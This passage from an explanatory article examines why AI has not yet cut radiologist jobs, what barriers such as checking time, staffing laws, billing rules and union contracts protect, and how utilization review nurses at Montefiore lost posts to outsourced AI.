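Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz's suggestion. Mohammed Suhail, in San Diego, said that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient deaths. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful.

The dispute is partly about how often AI wrongly calls a scan negative. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same panel that his system's AI was wrong in only about 3 of 10,000 negative results for women not at high risk. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he later said that people had misrepresented his position and that he meant only low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan. Even so, the figure is surprisingly low compared with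 the Swedish trial, where about 16 of every 10,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. Lubarsky's figure may cover a shorter period or easier cases, so a hospital should find out how he counted before its radiologists stop reading scans that AI calls negative.

#### The rest of the job, and more scans

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study at three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. But these other tasks alone can't explain the lack of job losses. If AI took over all the reading and hospitals could combine the remaining tasks into full-time jobs, they would need only 64 radiologists for every 100 they had before. A reader commenting on Mousa's article adds that many radiologists now work remotely and do little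 except read scans.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions dividing jobs into tasks. He wrote in 2025 that he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He thinks people see a job as a bundle of separate tasks mainly when it is someone else's job. Mousa disagrees with him about how well AI performs. She reports that the software's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital, and that a radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Better models may have fixed some of these problems, but a hospital would still have to test them on its own scans.

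Growing demand could take up much of the time saved. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Faster scans also gave doctors a reason to order more of them. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs. If demand rose that much again and the other tasks grew at the same rate, the number of radiologists in the calculation would rise from 64 to 102.

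All of these explanations are consistent with what has happened in the United States, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Checking takes too long | Where the law allows AI-only reading, hospitals still have a radiologist read every scan because they can't otherwise catch the errors |
| Law and payment rules | Reading hours fall soon after the rules change |
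| The rest of the job | Remote radiologists who only read scans lose work before those on hospital staff |
| Growing demand | Reading time per scan falls, but the number of scans rises enough to fill the day |

Europe may soon provide a test of how AI affects radiologists' jobs. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that since September the company Vara has had permission to report normal breast scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. Pay may change before the number of jobs does. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast radiologist Wendie Berg points out that pay in her specialty now depends mainly on the volume of work, some of which AI could take away.

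### Is radiology a guide to other jobs?

West thinks radiology is a poor guide to what AI will do to most occupations, because the law protects radiologists unusually well. He took a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, and a provider could bill for it only in combination with human labour. A hospital that replaced a radiologist would therefore lose the fee and, because of the insurers' exclusions, might have to pay for any mistake itself.

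One commenter objected that patients were never likely to buy the software, because hospitals would take the scans and send them to an AI company. West replied that the real restriction is the licence, which a hospital's unlicensed staff also lack. The commenter also suggested that these uses may be illegal partly because the software isn't good enough yet, in which case radiology does offer some evidence about AI's limits. West conceded that the products probably aren't more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, which also require a professional's examination, but he called that a very high standard.

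His argument matters for nursing because nursing jobs are unevenly protected. A radiologist's reading earns the hospital a fee, but American hospitals generally don't bill separately for a nurse's chart review. The 12 nurses at Montefiore were a wage cost, and no rule like Medicare's on the final read required the hospital to keep them. Radiologists' job security is therefore a poor reason to expect utilization review nurses to keep their jobs.

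### Finding the barrier that binds

Bedside nurses' jobs have protections besides the difficulty of checking AI work, so it's easy to credit that difficulty when another barrier is responsible. One way to tell which barrier protects a job is to imagine removing the barriers one at a time.

California law allows no more than five patients per nurse on a surgical ward, so a ward with 30 patients needs six nurses on each 12-hour night shift. Suppose each patient needs three five-minute checks a night to see whether they are stable. Sensors and AI could make the same assessment, but at present this would save no time because a nurse would still have to visit the patient to confirm it.

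1. Imagine a perfect, instant test of whether the AI is right. Each nurse saves 75 minutes, or 450 minutes across the ward. That is less than one nurse's shift of 720 minutes, and the patients still need medicines, clean dressings and help getting to the toilet. The main barrier to cutting a post is now physical work.
2. Imagine that machines also take over 45 minutes of each nurse's physical work. The total saving reaches 720 minutes, so five nurses could do the work of six. But they would have six patients each, which the law forbids. The staffing rule is now the barrier.
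3. Imagine the same ward in a state without that rule. A union contract might still delay the cut, or patients might object. A frightened patient may want a nurse at 2 a.m. whatever the sensors show. The ward could offer patients a choice and count how many ask for a person.

Easier checks would change the first step of the nurses' night shift, but they wouldn't eliminate any jobs until the other barriers were gone too. Utilization review involves no physical work and has no legal limit on patients per nurse, so the same improvement could eliminate jobs there much sooner.

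Anaeze Offodile, chief strategy officer at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, told Scientific American that some AI projects had stalled because of faulty algorithms, poor implementation or a low return on investment.

### What union contracts protect

The Montefiore nurses thought they had won protection against AI when their strike ended. Under a clause quoted in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026), if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet the union to "avoid those impacts". The union says no such meeting took place.

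The clause applies only to AI, and it requires a conversation but doesn't guarantee jobs. Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. Even if that argument holds under the contract, it is a weak defence of the decision, because a hospital that doesn't know how a supplier does the work will find it hard to judge what could go wrong. A clause that covered any technology or outside contractor would avoid the argument about what counts as AI. Seniority, an older protection, has been more useful to the 12 nurses, who can use it to claim other posts at the hospital, though some are retiring instead.

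Besides AI, the striking nurses' complaints included unsafe staffing, health benefits and violence at work (AJMC, 2026). Staffing and AI are connected, because a hospital with too few nurses has more reason to buy AI, and its nurses have less time to check it. National Nurses United argues that employers use AI to justify such conditions. But Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, writes that she has heard some nurses say automation and virtual nursing could relieve their overwork.

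Other contracts give nurses a say earlier. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won their first AI protections this autumn, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). At Northwell's South Shore University Hospital, nurses can review AI before the hospital introduces it, which Kane calls a first for a nurses' contract in New York State. While they still have some influence over the purchase, nurses with that right could ask for a planted-error test and a record of how long each check takes.
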